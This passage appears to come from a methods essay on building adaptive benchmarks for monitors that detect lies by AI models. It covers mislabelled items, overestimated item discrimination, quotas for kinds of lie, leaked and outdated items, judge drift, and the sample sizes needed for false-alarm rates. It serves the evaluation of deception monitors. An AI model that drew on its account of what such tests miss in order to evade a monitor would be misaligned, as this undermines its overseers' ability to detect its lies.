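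A probe always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, so its pass rate on a single lie is either 0 or 1. For probes, the search would have to use the pass rate over a group of similar lies. The reference panel is worth copying unchanged, because if an analyst keeps only lies that one judge missed, that judge will necessarily score zero on them and any other detector will look better. The analyst should estimate difficulty with a varied panel and compare detectors that were not used to select the lies.

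A few well-placed items can noticeably narrow the gaps in a benchmark. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* describes rewriting existing questions to fall in the middle of a gap. Adding three of these items to a benchmark reduced the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Wrong labels and lucky items

An adaptive test can give strong detectors a disproportionate share of mislabelled items. Suppose that, of 1,000 answers labelled as lies, 50 are lies that are hard to detect and 20 are actually honest. Most detectors will judge those 20 honest and be marked wrong, so the items will look hard. They are 2% of the set but 29% of the 70 items that look hardest, and a strong detector will get most of its items from those 70.

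Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. Their adaptive tests included an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100, compared with 0.75 for random tests. Mislabelled questions tend to have low estimated discrimination, and the program avoids such items because they give little information. This requires good estimates of each item's discrimination, which Hofmann and colleagues could get from 102 models. With a dozen lie detectors, an analyst might have to use the Rasch model, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, so the program could not avoid mislabelled items this way. Reviewers should therefore check the hardest items before an adaptive test uses them.

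Small samples also make some items seem more discriminating than they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated those items' discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, one of the refusal benchmarks, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. Since information depends on a², an item that keeps 28% of its discrimination keeps about 8% of its peak information. Priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised the share of discrimination kept to 68%. An analyst should therefore test a short set on detectors that weren't used to choose it.

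### Missing kinds of lie

A program that selects items only by how informative they are may exclude whole kinds of lie. If false denials discriminate poorly among current detectors, it will choose few of them, even if a user cares about them most. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread 25 items over all eight benchmarks instead of using a test for truthfulness alone, the rank correlation for the truthfulness benchmark fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

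The usual way to make sure the chosen items cover every category is to set quotas. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends listing the categories to cover, with a minimum number of items and a target spread of difficulties for each. For lie detection, the analyst could set quotas by kind of lie and subject model, then choose the most informative items within each quota.

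Some lies that every current detector catches are also worth keeping. They don't help rank the current detectors, but a new detector that misses them has a serious fault that a test of only hard lies might not reveal.

### Leaked items and outdated difficulties

Adaptive tests reuse their best items often, so developers may come to recognise them or train on them. Li and colleagues choose at random among the five most informative items at each step. On average, each item was given to no more than 12% of models, and any two tests shared between 11% and 23% of their items. A lie-detection team could also keep part of its bank private and compare results on published and unpublished lies. If a detector catches 90% of the published lies but only 70% of unpublished lies of the same kind and estimated difficulty, it has probably learned something specific to the published set.

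Difficulty estimates also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated one benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the mean error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model answered correctly all get about the same difficulty, so the test cannot rank new models that can answer some of them. A deception detection test would have the same problem with the first detector to catch lies that all earlier detectors missed.

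A new subject model causes a bigger change, because the same prompt will produce a different lie with different activations. Researchers should treat these lies as new items. Even rewording can change an item's properties. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports an average rank correlation of only 0.10 between the discriminations estimated for the same maths questions in different languages. A team can update the scale by running a few unchanged detectors on both the old and the new lies.

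Those detectors have to stay unchanged, which is hard to guarantee for a judge that runs on a company's servers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one such model gave different results on 33.6% of the truthfulness items after two months, when they expected about 2% from ordinary variation. Judges with open weights are safer.

### False alarms at a rate of 1%

A short test can estimate skill fairly well but still provide almost no information about rare false alarms. If a detector flags none of the 25 honest transcripts in a short test, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is still 11%. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 3% would flag none of the 25 almost half the time.

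Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest transcripts with no false alarms. If the detector flags 10 out of 1,000 honest transcripts, the measured rate is 1% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Estimating a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 honest transcripts.

The honest transcripts used to measure false alarms must be a random sample of the traffic that the monitor will see. An adaptive test would pick honest transcripts that the detector is about equally likely to flag or pass, so the detector would flag close to half of them, whatever its false alarm rate in ordinary use. Ordinary honest conversations are much easier to collect than verified lies, so a team can measure false alarms on a large random sample and select only the lies carefully.
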